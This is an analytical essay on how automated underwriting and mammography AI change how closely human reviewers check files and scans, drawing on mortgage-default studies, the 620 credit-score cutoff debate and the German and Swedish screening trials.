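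Foote and colleagues, drawing on a 2000 article by John Straka, report that Freddie Mac scored 700 of 1,000 loans on its Gold Measure Worksheet in a few hours, and about half passed. Underwriters then reviewed all 1,000 by hand, which took six months. They also passed about half, but the loans they passed differed substantially from those that had passed on the worksheet.

In their first three years, loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of loans that passed, and the gap in 30-day delinquencies was even wider. Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings did "not much better (if better) than flipping coins". The loans that the underwriters had failed performed almost exactly like the ones they had passed.

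Freddie Mac later put the loans through emulated versions of Loan Prospector. Three Freddie Mac employees, Susan Wharton Gates, Cindy Waldron and Peter Zorn, reported the results in a 2003 paper, *Automated Underwriting*. The delinquency figures below give each group's 90-day rate relative to the average for all the loans, which is 1.00.

| Who accepted the loan | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency |
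|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and underwriters | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Program only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Underwriters only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The underwriters accepted 51.6% of the loans, and those loans had a delinquency rate of 1.04, slightly worse than average. The 1995 version of Loan Prospector accepted 44.8%, with a rate of about 0.21. The 2000 version accepted over 87%, far more than the underwriters did, and still had a lower delinquency rate than theirs, at 0.70.

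The top two rows of the table are most relevant to two-stage review, because they show what the underwriters' opinion added once the program had accepted a loan. With the 1995 version, accepted loans that the underwriters disliked did exactly as well as those they liked, so an underwriter's doubts had a likelihood ratio of about 1. That is too weak to justify refusing an approved file even when a missed defect costs 50 times as much as a wrongful refusal. With the 2000 version, the accepted loans they disliked did slightly worse.

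These comparisons rest on few delinquent loans. A footnote in the paper implies that roughly one loan in ten became 90 days delinquent. If so, the top two groups contained only about five delinquent loans each under the 1995 version, so a real difference between them could easily have gone unnoticed. They contained about 30 each under the 2000 version, which is still too few to rule out a difference of 50%.

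### Why the underwriters may have done so badly

Freddie Mac had an interest in the result, since it was promoting Loan Prospector to lenders and charging them to use it. The 2000 version may also have benefited from hindsight, because by then Freddie Mac had several more years of loan records to learn from, possibly including those of these same loans.

The choice of loans put the underwriters at a disadvantage. The original lender had underwritten every loan by hand and turned down the applications that looked worst. Freddie Mac's underwriters were therefore looking for risks that others with similar training had missed, while the scorecard was a new kind of check. If the lender had used the program to choose the loans, running it again would have found little, and the underwriters might have looked more useful.

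The loans were also unusual because quality-control staff had already flagged them. Underwriters relied on the guidelines to separate good loans from bad ones, and the guidelines were less helpful when all the loans seemed to fall outside them. If the underwriters saw their task as judging compliance, they could have done it correctly and still failed to predict who would default.

Foote and colleagues do not say whether the underwriters had seen the worksheet scores, although the scoring came first. The scores seem to have had little influence. The underwriters agreed with the 1995 version of Loan Prospector on 52% of the loans, and two unrelated sets of ratings with the same acceptance rates would agree on 50%. The worksheet and Loan Prospector both came from Freddie Mac's default models, so underwriters who had followed the worksheet should have agreed with the program more often. The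 comparison therefore seems to have tested their unaided judgement, and it can't show how they would have behaved if they had first seen an "accept" from the program.

Even with these doubts, the results are serious evidence against the assumption that more human scrutiny of credit risk would have made lending safer. They also fit a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac told lenders to match the depth of their review to the borrower's credit score.

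But the table also shows how quickly a sensible level of trust can become outdated. The loans that the 1995 version accepted accounted for about 9% of all delinquencies in the sample. Those that the 2000 version accepted accounted for about 61%, and their delinquency rate was more than three times as high. Freddie Mac had good reasons to accept more borrowers, but by 2000 an "accept" no longer meant what it had when an underwriter learned in 1995 how much to rely on it. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, the underwriter's standard should have changed when the program's did.

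### Breast scans marked as normal

Breast screening offers a larger and more recent test, with professionals making real decisions. In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either one finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI system (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

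The system tagged 57% of the scans as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening a scan. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but alerted a radiologist to one of these only after the radiologist had judged it unsuspicious. The remaining scans had no label.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women when they used the AI. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. The researchers could not time radiologists who worked without the AI, so the "normal" scans may have taken less time partly because they were easier to read.

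The system also assessed the scans of women in the comparison group, but their radiologists did not see the results. Researchers can therefore compare scans that the AI rated normal and at least one reader saw tagged with those that the AI rated normal but neither reader saw tagged.

| Scans the AI rated normal | Tag visible | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
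| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the other radiologists' rate. This gap is consistent with the tag leading them to miss cancers. But the numbers are small, the difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and the figures are not adjusted for differences between radiologists or patients.

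The recall figures do not fit the view that radiologists sensibly raised their threshold for recall. A higher threshold should lead to fewer false alarms as well as more missed cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false recalls in this way. But in the raw figures, radiologists recalled slightly more women when the tag was visible. If the drop in cancers found is real and the patients were similar, the radiologists had become somewhat worse at telling women with cancer from those without it.

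Any such loss was small compared with the benefit of the alerts, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that the radiologists had first judged unsuspicious. But a clinic could keep the alerts and hide the "normal" tags, so the rise in detection does not show that reading tagged scans quickly is harmless.

A stronger argument for spending less time on these scans is that radiologists gained little from reading them. They recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose scans had the tag and found 20 cancers, about 95 recalls for each. Among the other women in that group, they recalled about six for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls. Whether 95 recalls per cancer are too many depends on how one weighs the anxiety and tests that follow a false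 alarm against a missed cancer.

This calculation covers only the cancers that somebody found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers, even with two readers. Until PRAIM has two or three years of follow-up, nobody can say how many women with a "normal" tag had cancers that the software and both radiologists missed.

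Another weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI system's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, and several checks gave similar results. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, the company that makes the system.

### One reader instead of two

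The Swedish MASAI trial is better evidence on missed cancers because it assigned women to the AI at random and counted the cancers that came to light after screening. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Two radiologists read every scan in the comparison group.

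*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

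| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), within the limit of 1.20 that the researchers set in advance. The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers, but it makes a large increase unlikely. It is the best evidence that an organisation can give most cases less human attention without missing more overall.

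However, the totals combine scans of every score, and radiologists also had the AI's help in finding suspicious areas. Better detection among high-scoring scans could therefore hide an increase in misses among low-scoring ones. *Performance across different versions* gives some reason to check for such an increase. In Norwegian data, the AI gave its top score to about 90% of the cancers radiologists had detected at screening, but to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two, although some may not have been visible to anyone at the time.

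The trial's policy also changed how many radiologists read a scan. A radiologist working alone on a low-scoring scan may have studied it as carefully as ever. The results support moving effort to riskier cases, but they are weaker evidence that an individual reviewer can safely look less closely.

### Facts that only the reviewer can check

The software and the radiologist examine the same image, but a mortgage program works from figures that someone has typed in and has no way to check them with the borrower's employer.

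The approval in the running example raised the odds ninefold because the program approved 90% of sound files and only 10% of defective ones. Suppose a borrower has overstated their income and the program uses the false figure. The application looks sound, so the program will approve it about as often as one that is. An approval is then no evidence that the income is true. If 2% of all applications overstate income in this way, about 2% of the approved ones will too. The share could be higher, because people exaggerate their income to get approved. The underwriter should check income on an approved file just as closely as if there were no program.

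False or inflated figures were a real possibility. Foote and colleagues cite research on five states where, in 2005 and 2006, the average income on mortgage records was up to 30% higher than the incomes comparable homeowners reported in a census survey. In 2000, the gap was no more than 10%. Some of the increase may be innocent, since borrowers had to document more of their real income to qualify for larger loans as house prices rose.

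According to *Automated Underwriting*, lenders paid about $20 for each loan application and could resubmit it up to 15 times. A loan officer might use the extra attempts to correct a mistake or propose a smaller loan, but could also learn which income would turn a "caution" into an "accept". An approval after several attempts is weaker evidence than an approval on the first, unless somebody has checked what changed.

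This limit suggests a way to tell whether underwriters relax for good reasons. If they do, they should spend less time second-guessing a borrower's credit history but as much as ever on pay slips and bank statements. They should also become stricter when the program starts accepting riskier loans. Anchored or tired underwriters would probably ease off on the pay slips too, and those paid for each loan they complete would have no reason to become stricter.

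## Did a credit score change how closely underwriters looked?

In July 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to use a borrower's FICO score to decide how closely to review their credit history. Fair Isaac designed the score to predict missed payments from a person's credit record. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. Because the instructions changed abruptly at certain scores, economists could later compare borrowers just above a cutoff with nearly identical borrowers just below it. This comparison is probably the closest thing mortgage lending has to an experiment on how closely reviewers look.

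### Three depths of review

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), quote the instructions, which set two cutoffs.

| FICO score | Review | What the lender had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic | Underwrite the file "as required to confirm" the borrower's willingness to repay |
| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive | Underwrite every aspect of the credit history |
| Below 620 | Cautious | Review the history in particular detail, and presume the borrower unwilling to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances |

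The "cautious" review therefore required more effort from the underwriter and also lowered the amount of evidence needed to refuse the loan.

Freddie Mac wanted both to review risky loans more strictly and to spend less work on safe ones. Michael Stamper, the executive who wrote the letter, worried about falling credit quality. He said in American Banker's *Agencies* that too many lenders were competing for too few loans and might be finding ways to qualify borrowers they would once have ignored.

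Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs. According to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, it told lenders that borrowers with low scores accounted for about half of all defaults, although loans to borrowers scoring below 620 typically made up only about 1% of a portfolio. By one account that Bubb and Kaufman cite, Fannie Mae also had a defensive reason to follow, because lenders had begun sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. By 1997, when a borrower scored above 660, Fannie Mae required lenders only to verify that the credit history was complete.

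Neither company made 620 a minimum. Fannie Mae wrote that an underwriter could approve a lower score if other strengths made up for it, and both companies kept buying such loans. But lenders had agreed by contract to follow the guidelines, and a lender that ignored them could lose its right to sell loans to the two companies.

### How the cutoffs entered the software

Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector calculated risk as a smooth function of the credit score, in which one point made little difference. But Freddie Mac executives told Bubb and Kaufman that the programs also contained "overwrites", rules for certain categories of borrowers, such as those with scores below 620. A borrower at 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to get an "accept" than a similar borrower at 619.

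Since an "accept" usually ended the credit review, the extra point could determine whether anyone judged the borrower's credit at all. In a manual review, staff asked about unusual sources of income, savings and recent financial shocks, and sometimes interviewed the applicant in person.

The software also extended the cutoffs to loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would never own. Lenders used the two programs for loans they meant to keep and for loans they sold to private investors, who often required lenders to use them.

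### Why compare 619 with 620?

Borrowers with high and low credit scores differ in many ways, so comparing them reveals little about how closely lenders reviewed their applications. But borrowers at 619 and 620 are almost the same. The number of people at each score changes smoothly across the population, and borrowers at 620 should be very slightly less likely to default. If they default clearly more often, lenders must have treated the two groups differently. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

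Bubb and Kaufman offer a simple model of why a sensible lender would use a cutoff. A detailed review has a fixed cost, but it catches fewer bad loans as borrowers get safer. To use invented figures, suppose a review costs $600 and catches 30% of the people who would default, and each default costs the lender $40,000. The review pays for itself only if the chance of default is above 5%, since 30% of 5% of $40,000 is $600.

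Suppose there are 1,000 applicants on each side of that line, all with a chance of default very close to 5%. On the riskier side, the lender reviews everyone and rejects 15 of the 50 who would default. It makes 985 loans, and 35 of them, or 3.6%, default. On the safer side, it reviews nobody and makes 1,000 loans, and 50 of them, or 5%, default. Crossing to the safer side therefore raises both the number of loans and the default rate, even though the lender has made no mistake.

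The design has a weakness if borrowers can choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. Fair Isaac says that improving a score takes three to six months, which makes it difficult to target an exact score. But among federally insured loans from 2008 and 2009, Bubb and Kaufman found unusually many borrowers at exactly 620 and 660, and they suggest that some people waited to apply until they reached the cutoff. When they exclude loans at exactly those scores, the jump in the number of loans remains at 620 but disappears at 660.

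### Loans that were easier to sell

The first economists to use the cutoff were studying whether lenders had become careless because they sold most of their mortgages to investors, as many people suspected. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) found that subprime loans just above the cutoff defaulted 10% to 25% more often than similar loans just below it.

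In a working paper revised the following year, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) studied more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to private investors. The effect appeared in low-documentation loans, for which borrowers supplied little or no proof of income. On average, about 110% more of these loans were just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. About 5% of low-documentation loans defaulted, so the increase in defaults was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The gap in defaults opened about four months after the loans were made and lasted for up to two years.

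Keys and colleagues attributed the gap to how easily lenders could sell the loans. In their account, private investors used a score of 620 as a rule of thumb and were more eager to buy loans above it. Investors could see a borrower's score and the terms of the loan, but not whether the borrower's job seemed secure. A lender that expected to sell the loan had little reason to spend time finding out, because the investor would bear any loss.

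For comparison, Keys and colleagues looked at loans with full documentation. The number of these loans doubled at a score of 600 instead of 620, but defaults did not rise significantly. The researchers reasoned that when a borrower has documented their income, a lender has less to discover by looking harder.

The argument was weakened because the sample included only loans that lenders had sold. The researchers could count the sold loans on each side of 620 but not the loans that lenders had kept. Twice as many sold loans could mean that each loan was easier to sell, or that lenders were approving twice as many borrowers and selling the same share of them as before.

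### Did lenders sell a larger share?

Bubb and Kaufman obtained a database that included the loans lenders had kept. The table gives their estimates of what changed at a score of 620. They counted a loan as defaulted if a payment was at least 61 days late within three years, or within 18 months for loans from 2008 and 2009. "Jumbo" loans exceeded the legal limit on the size of loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, which was $417,000 in most of the country in 2006 and 2007.

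| Loans | Rise in number at 620 | Default rate, below and above | Share sold, below and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the size limit, 2003–2007 | 36% | 23.2%, 26.5% | 93.5%, 92.9% |
| Jumbo, 2003–2007 | 84% | 31.2%, 34.6% | 80.7%, 82.7% |
| All, 2008–2009 | 45% | 13.4%, 14.1% | 97.4%, 97.6% |
| Federally insured or guaranteed, 2008–2009 | 40% | 13.4%, 14.3% | 99.9%, 100% |

For loans within the size limit, lending and defaults jumped but the share sold fell slightly. At 660, the number of loans also rose, by 11%, and the default rate went from 15.3% to 17.4%, while the share sold barely moved. If lenders had relaxed their checks because loans above the cutoffs were easier to sell, they should have sold a larger share of those loans. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that lenders were following instructions from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the software.

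They also found that low-documentation loans became more common at both cutoffs. This is more direct evidence of lighter review than the default rate is, because deciding whether to ask for documents is part of reviewing a borrower.

The first row of the table gives a rough estimate of the stricter review's effect. For every 100 loans at 619, there were 136 at 620, and about 23 and 36 of them defaulted, respectively. The 36 extra loans added 13 defaults, a rate of about 36%. If those extra borrowers resemble the ones whom lenders turned away at 619, the stricter review kept out 13 defaulters and 23 people who would have kept up their payments for at least three years.

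The lenders' review did separate riskier borrowers from safer ones, and it turned away fewer than two sound borrowers for each default avoided. That is a better record than Freddie Mac's own underwriters had when the company tested them against its scorecard. But the comparison somewhat overstates how well the reviewers did. Loans above 620 also had riskier terms. For example, interest-only loans rose from 5.0% to 7.8% of the total. Some of the extra defaults may have come from these terms rather than from missed warnings about the borrower. The collapse in house prices also caused many defaults that might not have happened otherwise.

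### The dispute over pooling

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two markets. They argued that researchers should analyse loans meant for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac separately from loans meant for private investors. If only private investors followed the 620 rule, adding millions of other loans would hide the rule's effect on sales.

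Separating the markets revealed the expected pattern among low-documentation loans for private investors. At a credit score of 620, the share of loans sold rose by 5.4 percentage points from about 72%, and the default rate rose by 7.1 points from about 35%. Lenders also sold the loans above 620 about a month sooner. In *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013) maintain that no other kind of loan shows a difference in defaults at the cutoff.

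Separating the markets requires some guesswork, because an unsold loan has no buyer to identify its market. In one version of the analysis, the researchers assigned all unsold loans to the private market. In another, they used each loan's characteristics to estimate the probability that it was meant for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) challenged the assumption behind both methods, that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans in one closed market and private investors in another. Of the loans within the size limit, 18% had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private investors at another. These changes of owner are hard to reconcile with closed markets, though they don't prove that both kinds of buyer would have wanted the loans when the lenders made them.

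They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone. Lenders asked for fewer documents above 620, so the cutoff changed which borrowers were in that group. Low-documentation loans defaulted less often than fully documented ones just below 620 (22% against 25%), but more often just above it (30% against 26%). Riskier borrowers seem to have moved into the low-documentation group where lenders were less strict, which would exaggerate the jump in that group's defaults.

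The two sides disagree even about a simple count. Bubb and Kaufman looked only at loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, so they did not have to guess about unsold loans. At a credit score of 620, the number of these loans rose by about half and the default rate rose from 16.8% to 20.0%. The other side had found no jump for such loans in the same commercial database. Bubb and Kaufman could not reproduce that result, and report that they asked for the code behind it but did not receive it.

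### Jumbo loans and the years after the crash

Jumbo loans avoid the pooling problem because the law barred Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from buying them. The share of jumbo loans sold rose at 620, from about 81% to 83%, as the ease-of-sale explanation predicts. But the number of loans roughly doubled, from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620. Bubb and Kaufman think it implausible that lenders would make so many more loans because of such a small rise in the chance of selling each one. At 660, jumbo lending and defaults jumped with no significant change in the share sold.

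A small rise in loan sales could also be a result of the lighter review rather than its cause. A lender that has investigated a borrower closely knows things that the loan's buyer does not, so the buyer may suspect that the lender is keeping the best loans for itself. Buyers have less reason to suspect this when lenders investigate less, which could make them more willing to buy.

Private issuers created $1,146 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and only $58 billion in 2008. The jump in the number of loans at 620 grew despite this collapse, though it should have shrunk or disappeared if private investors' preferences had caused it. Among loans from 1997 to 2000, the number rose by only about 6% at the cutoff, and the jump was largest in 2009 and 2010.

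These later loans provide weaker evidence at 620 than at 660. The default rate at 620 rose by 0.7 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance, perhaps because Bubb and Kaufman could follow the loans for only 18 months. Fannie Mae had also introduced minimum credit scores in 2008, so part of the growing jump in loan numbers may reflect who was eligible rather than how closely underwriters looked. The results at 660 are more convincing because the default rate there rose by 1.8 points, from 7.1%.

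Both sides also claimed support from laws against predatory lending that took effect in Georgia in 2002 and New Jersey in 2003. Keys and colleagues argued that the laws deterred investors, and found that the differences at 620 faded while the laws were in full force and returned after legislators weakened them. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, which would reduce defaults whether or not investors reacted. They found that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

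Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the cutoff itself. Their explanation accounts for the jumps at both scores and in all the markets they examined, and it rests on instructions that lenders are known to have received. In the published version, *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) say their work should make people less confident that selling loans led to lax screening.

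Ease of sale may still have affected how closely lenders looked. *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?* (Choi and Kim, 2020) measured scrutiny by how long lenders took to process each application. After jumbo loans became hard to sell at the end of 2007, lenders spent significantly more time on them than on smaller loans, which they could still sell. The gap widened most at banks with less capital and at those that relied more on selling their loans. Lenders may also have worried more about large loans as house prices fell, but the result fits the view that people check more carefully when they expect to bear the loss.

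### A rule, or a reviewer's judgement?

Both sides accept that lenders screened some borrowers with scores just above 620 less closely than those just below. They disagree about which loans this applied to, and about whether lenders were obeying an instruction or responding to an incentive. Neither explanation requires an underwriter to have misjudged a file because of the score.

A credit score summarises one part of the application, and an underwriter who sees a score of 640 still has to decide whether to lend, so the score is not a first-pass approval. The software's "accept" is an approval, but for most accepted loans it replaced the underwriter's credit judgement and so often left no second opinion to influence. Much of the difference at 620 may therefore be between files that were underwritten by hand and files that were not.

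The lighter review was also deliberate, since Freddie Mac had designed it to focus effort where defaults were likely. Much the same reasoning justifies a quicker look at files a good program has passed. The jump does not show that lenders reviewed borrowers above 620 less closely than they had before 1995. Lenders could have produced the same jump by reviewing those borrowers as they always had and reviewing borrowers below 620 more closely.

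Anchoring on the score would be hard to find in these data even if it were common. An underwriter swayed by the number should trust borrowers slightly more with each additional point. The effect on defaults would be gradual, with no jump at 620, and defaults already fall gradually as scores rise because borrowers with higher scores are safer.

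## Did mortgage standards loosen through the rules or through the reviewers?

Automated underwriting could have lowered mortgage standards by applying looser rules than underwriters did, or by leading the people who handled accepted loans to stop applying their own standards.

Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The mortgage payments would take nearly 45% of her income, and many lenders would have refused her. With automated underwriting, she got approval in three days. If her papers were in order, the people who handled her file were following a changed rule rather than being careless.

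If an applicant invented an income and nobody checked it, the human review failed, even if the rule was sound. Looser rules should therefore produce loans that look riskier on paper, while weaker review should produce loans that rely on false information or break the rules in force. Lenders could have made both kinds of loan at the same time.

### New rules at some lenders and old rules at others

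Comparing early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Desktop Underwriter can isolate the effect of the rules. Both groups of lenders worked with a program's verdict, but until about 1997 only Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the two groups' home purchase loans from 1992 to 1996. They matched loans by year, ZIP code, borrower's income group and type of buyer, so that local booms would not distort the results. They could not see borrowers' debt-to-income ratios, so they counted loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. At 1995 interest rates, payments on a loan of 2.5 times income would take about 27.5% of the borrower's income, including property tax and insurance. A household that also spent 8.5% of its income on other debts would reach the old 36% limit.

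After the systems arrived, the share of these large loans rose about two percentage points more at the Loan Prospector lenders, an increase of about 10% relative to the average share of 22%. The average loan also grew by about 5% of the borrower's income.

Lenders' accounts from the time suggest why. Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers with debt payments of up to 72% of income, twice the old limit of 36%. In the early years, it generally accepted such ratios only if borrowers had offsetting strengths, such as large savings or an excellent credit score. By 1999 both companies seem to have allowed high ratios much more widely.

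If the increase had come from a general decline in care at the Loan Prospector lenders, their other loans should have changed too. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan looked separately at federally backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which had to meet additional requirements whatever Loan Prospector allowed. The effect on those loans was close to zero. This is good evidence that the new rules caused the increase, although it leaves open whether an "accept" also made staff less careful with the loans that received one.

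The method would also miss some kinds of weaker review. If a borrower exaggerates their income and nobody notices, the loan looks smaller relative to income than it really is. A lender that stopped checking pay slips could appear to have become more cautious.

### What the new rules did to house prices

Borrowers who can take out larger loans can bid more for houses. To measure the effect, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated the share of each ZIP code's 1993 lending that came from future early users of Loan Prospector. Where this share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, house prices rose an additional 1.8% over the next three years. Prices in these areas had not diverged before the system arrived.

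The researchers compared early users of Desktop Underwriter with similar lenders that had adopted neither system and found no significant effect on prices. On this evidence, automated verdicts based on the old rules did not loosen lending enough to move prices. Speed did not matter much either, since the systems saved only about four days on an approved loan.

Shared rules also seem to have made house prices in different places move more alike. After 1994, prices in two counties moved together more closely if different lenders in each had adopted Loan Prospector. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that lenders' standards had varied because manual underwriting left them more discretion. When many lenders use one program, a change to its rules affects all of them at once, and there are fewer independent judgements to offset a mistake.

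### Was technology behind the boom of the 2000s?

Foote and colleagues agree that technology loosened income requirements in the 1990s, but they attribute the housing boom of the 2000s to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

They base this on how borrowing grew at different incomes. To use invented figures, suppose one household earns $30,000 and borrows $60,000, and another earns $100,000 and borrows $200,000. If lenders relax their income limits, the first household might borrow $80,000 while the second, which already has as large a loan as it wants, stays at $200,000, so debt becomes less closely tied to income. If both households instead expect house prices to rise sharply, both might borrow a third more, or $80,000 and about $267,000, and debt stays proportional to income.

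Foote and colleagues found the first pattern in the 1990s and the second in the 2000s. During the boom, the average size of new loans rose by similar proportions at all income levels, even after they corrected for second mortgages and for doubts about the incomes on lenders' records. Earlier researchers had shown that total lending grew fastest in poorer areas, which seemed to suggest relaxed limits, but that faster growth came from the number of loans rather than their size.

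On their account, standards still fell in the 2000s, but because lenders were optimistic about house prices. A lender that expects a house to gain value worries less about a borrower who cannot pay, because the borrower can sell the house and clear the debt. An underwriter who shared that expectation might knowingly approve a weaker application, whether or not a program had accepted it first.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan object that looser rules can also increase borrowing at every income level. In their data, Loan Prospector's effect was no larger for poorer borrowers than for richer ones. If that is right, the growth in loan sizes across incomes does not rule out a role for technology. They also point out that lenders adopted the systems gradually, whereas Foote and colleagues assumed that they took effect as soon as they appeared.

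Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend their estimates to later adopters and calculate that the two systems could have raised national house prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005. They acknowledge that this rests on strong assumptions, above all that the effects around a few early users would occur everywhere. The calculation also assumes that adoption was complete by 2000 and that each lender's effect was complete three years later, so it includes no further effect after 2003, although house prices kept rising until 2006. It also leaves out later software updates, which may have added to the effect, since the 2000 version of Loan Prospector accepted far more loans than the 1995 version.

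The case that mortgage standards loosened through the rules is therefore strong for the mid-1990s but much less certain for the peak of the boom. Optimism about house prices explains the peak years better, though it does not explain why so many loan files contained false information.

### An insurer that gave up its own guidelines

Human review could weaken because a company decided to do less of it. Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane removed underwriters from most accepted loans, and Freddie Mac used a credit score cutoff of 620 to tell lenders which borrowers needed a closer look. Mortgage insurers made a similar decision about their own reviews.

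When a borrower puts down less than 20%, the lender or the loan's buyer usually wants insurance against part of the loss from a default. An insurer that applies its own guidelines provides another check on the loan. MGIC, the largest private mortgage insurer, told federal regulators in a letter, *Credit Risk Retention* (2011), that in 2000 it began automatically insuring any loan that Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector had approved, provided the data were valid, even if the loan fell outside its published guidelines. It blamed pressure from its customers and from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Loans approved by the two systems grew from 14% of those it insured in 2000 to 65% in 2007.

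Among the approved loans made from 2004 to 2007, those outside MGIC's guidelines defaulted about twice as often as those within them. MGIC argued that enforcing the guidelines would have made a difference, and in 2007 it stopped automatically insuring some of these loans.

In MGIC's case, the rules were looser and there was no human reviewer. The automated systems approved loans that the guidelines would have excluded, and the insurer had already agreed not to object, so the loosening did not depend on an "accept" swaying its underwriters.

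The higher default rate does not prove that the guidelines were better than the systems' rules. Guidelines are meant to screen out riskier loans, so loans outside almost any guideline should default more often. Suppose 10% of the loans within the guidelines default and 20% of those outside them do. An insurer that refused the loans outside the guidelines would turn away four sound borrowers for every default it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the insurer's premiums and losses.

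MGIC also had an interest in the argument, since it was asking regulators to give private insurers a larger role. The letter is careless in places, and says Desktop Underwriter was introduced in 1998, about three years late. But MGIC had probably made the complaint before. Inside Mortgage Finance's *MGIC Reports Higher Delinquencies, Puts Some Blame on GSE Underwriting Systems*, apparently written well before the crash, reported that company officials partly blamed the systems when delinquencies rose from 2.19% to 2.41% in nine months. A rise that small could have had many causes.

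The letter has more useful evidence on false information. An insurer can cancel its coverage of a loan if it finds fraud or misrepresentation. MGIC cancelled coverage on 25.6% of the claims it settled on loans from 2007, compared with 3% for loans from 2003. The systems could not have caught most of these problems from the figures staff typed in.

The rate also varied between lenders, from 0.9% to 49.8% for loans made from 2005 to 2007 among the 50 lenders and loan servicers with which MGIC did the most business. The median was 13.8%. Two widely used programs can hardly explain that range by themselves. Differences in how carefully lenders checked their files are an obvious explanation, though the lenders also had different borrowers and lent in different places. MGIC also had more reason to search claims for grounds to cancel as its losses grew, which may explain part of the rise since 2003.

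### Failing grades that a bank overruled

Banks that turned mortgages into securities had another chance to catch bad loans before completing a purchase. They commonly hired outside firms to underwrite some of the loans again and check them against the original lender's guidelines.

The Second Circuit's *Fed. Hous. Fin. Agency v. Nomura Holding Am., Inc.* (2017) describes this process at Nomura, an investment bank. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought interests in seven pools of loans that Nomura put together between 2005 and 2007. Most of the loans were subprime or "Alt-A", a category between subprime and prime. Nomura did not dispute the facts about its reviews, only whether the reviews amounted to reasonable care.

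The seven pools contained 15,806 loans, and Nomura had checked the credit quality of about 40% of them. It reviewed nearly every loan in small batches, but only a sample from most of the large ones. Its traders sometimes agreed with the seller to limit the sample, which ranged from about 20% to 50% of the batch.

A computer program chose most of each sample by picking the loans that looked riskiest on paper. This is a sensible way to find borrowers with high debts or low credit scores, but a borrower who has invented a good income may not look risky. The manager who ran these reviews warned colleagues that his group's role had been "diminished to the point of that of a non effective entity".

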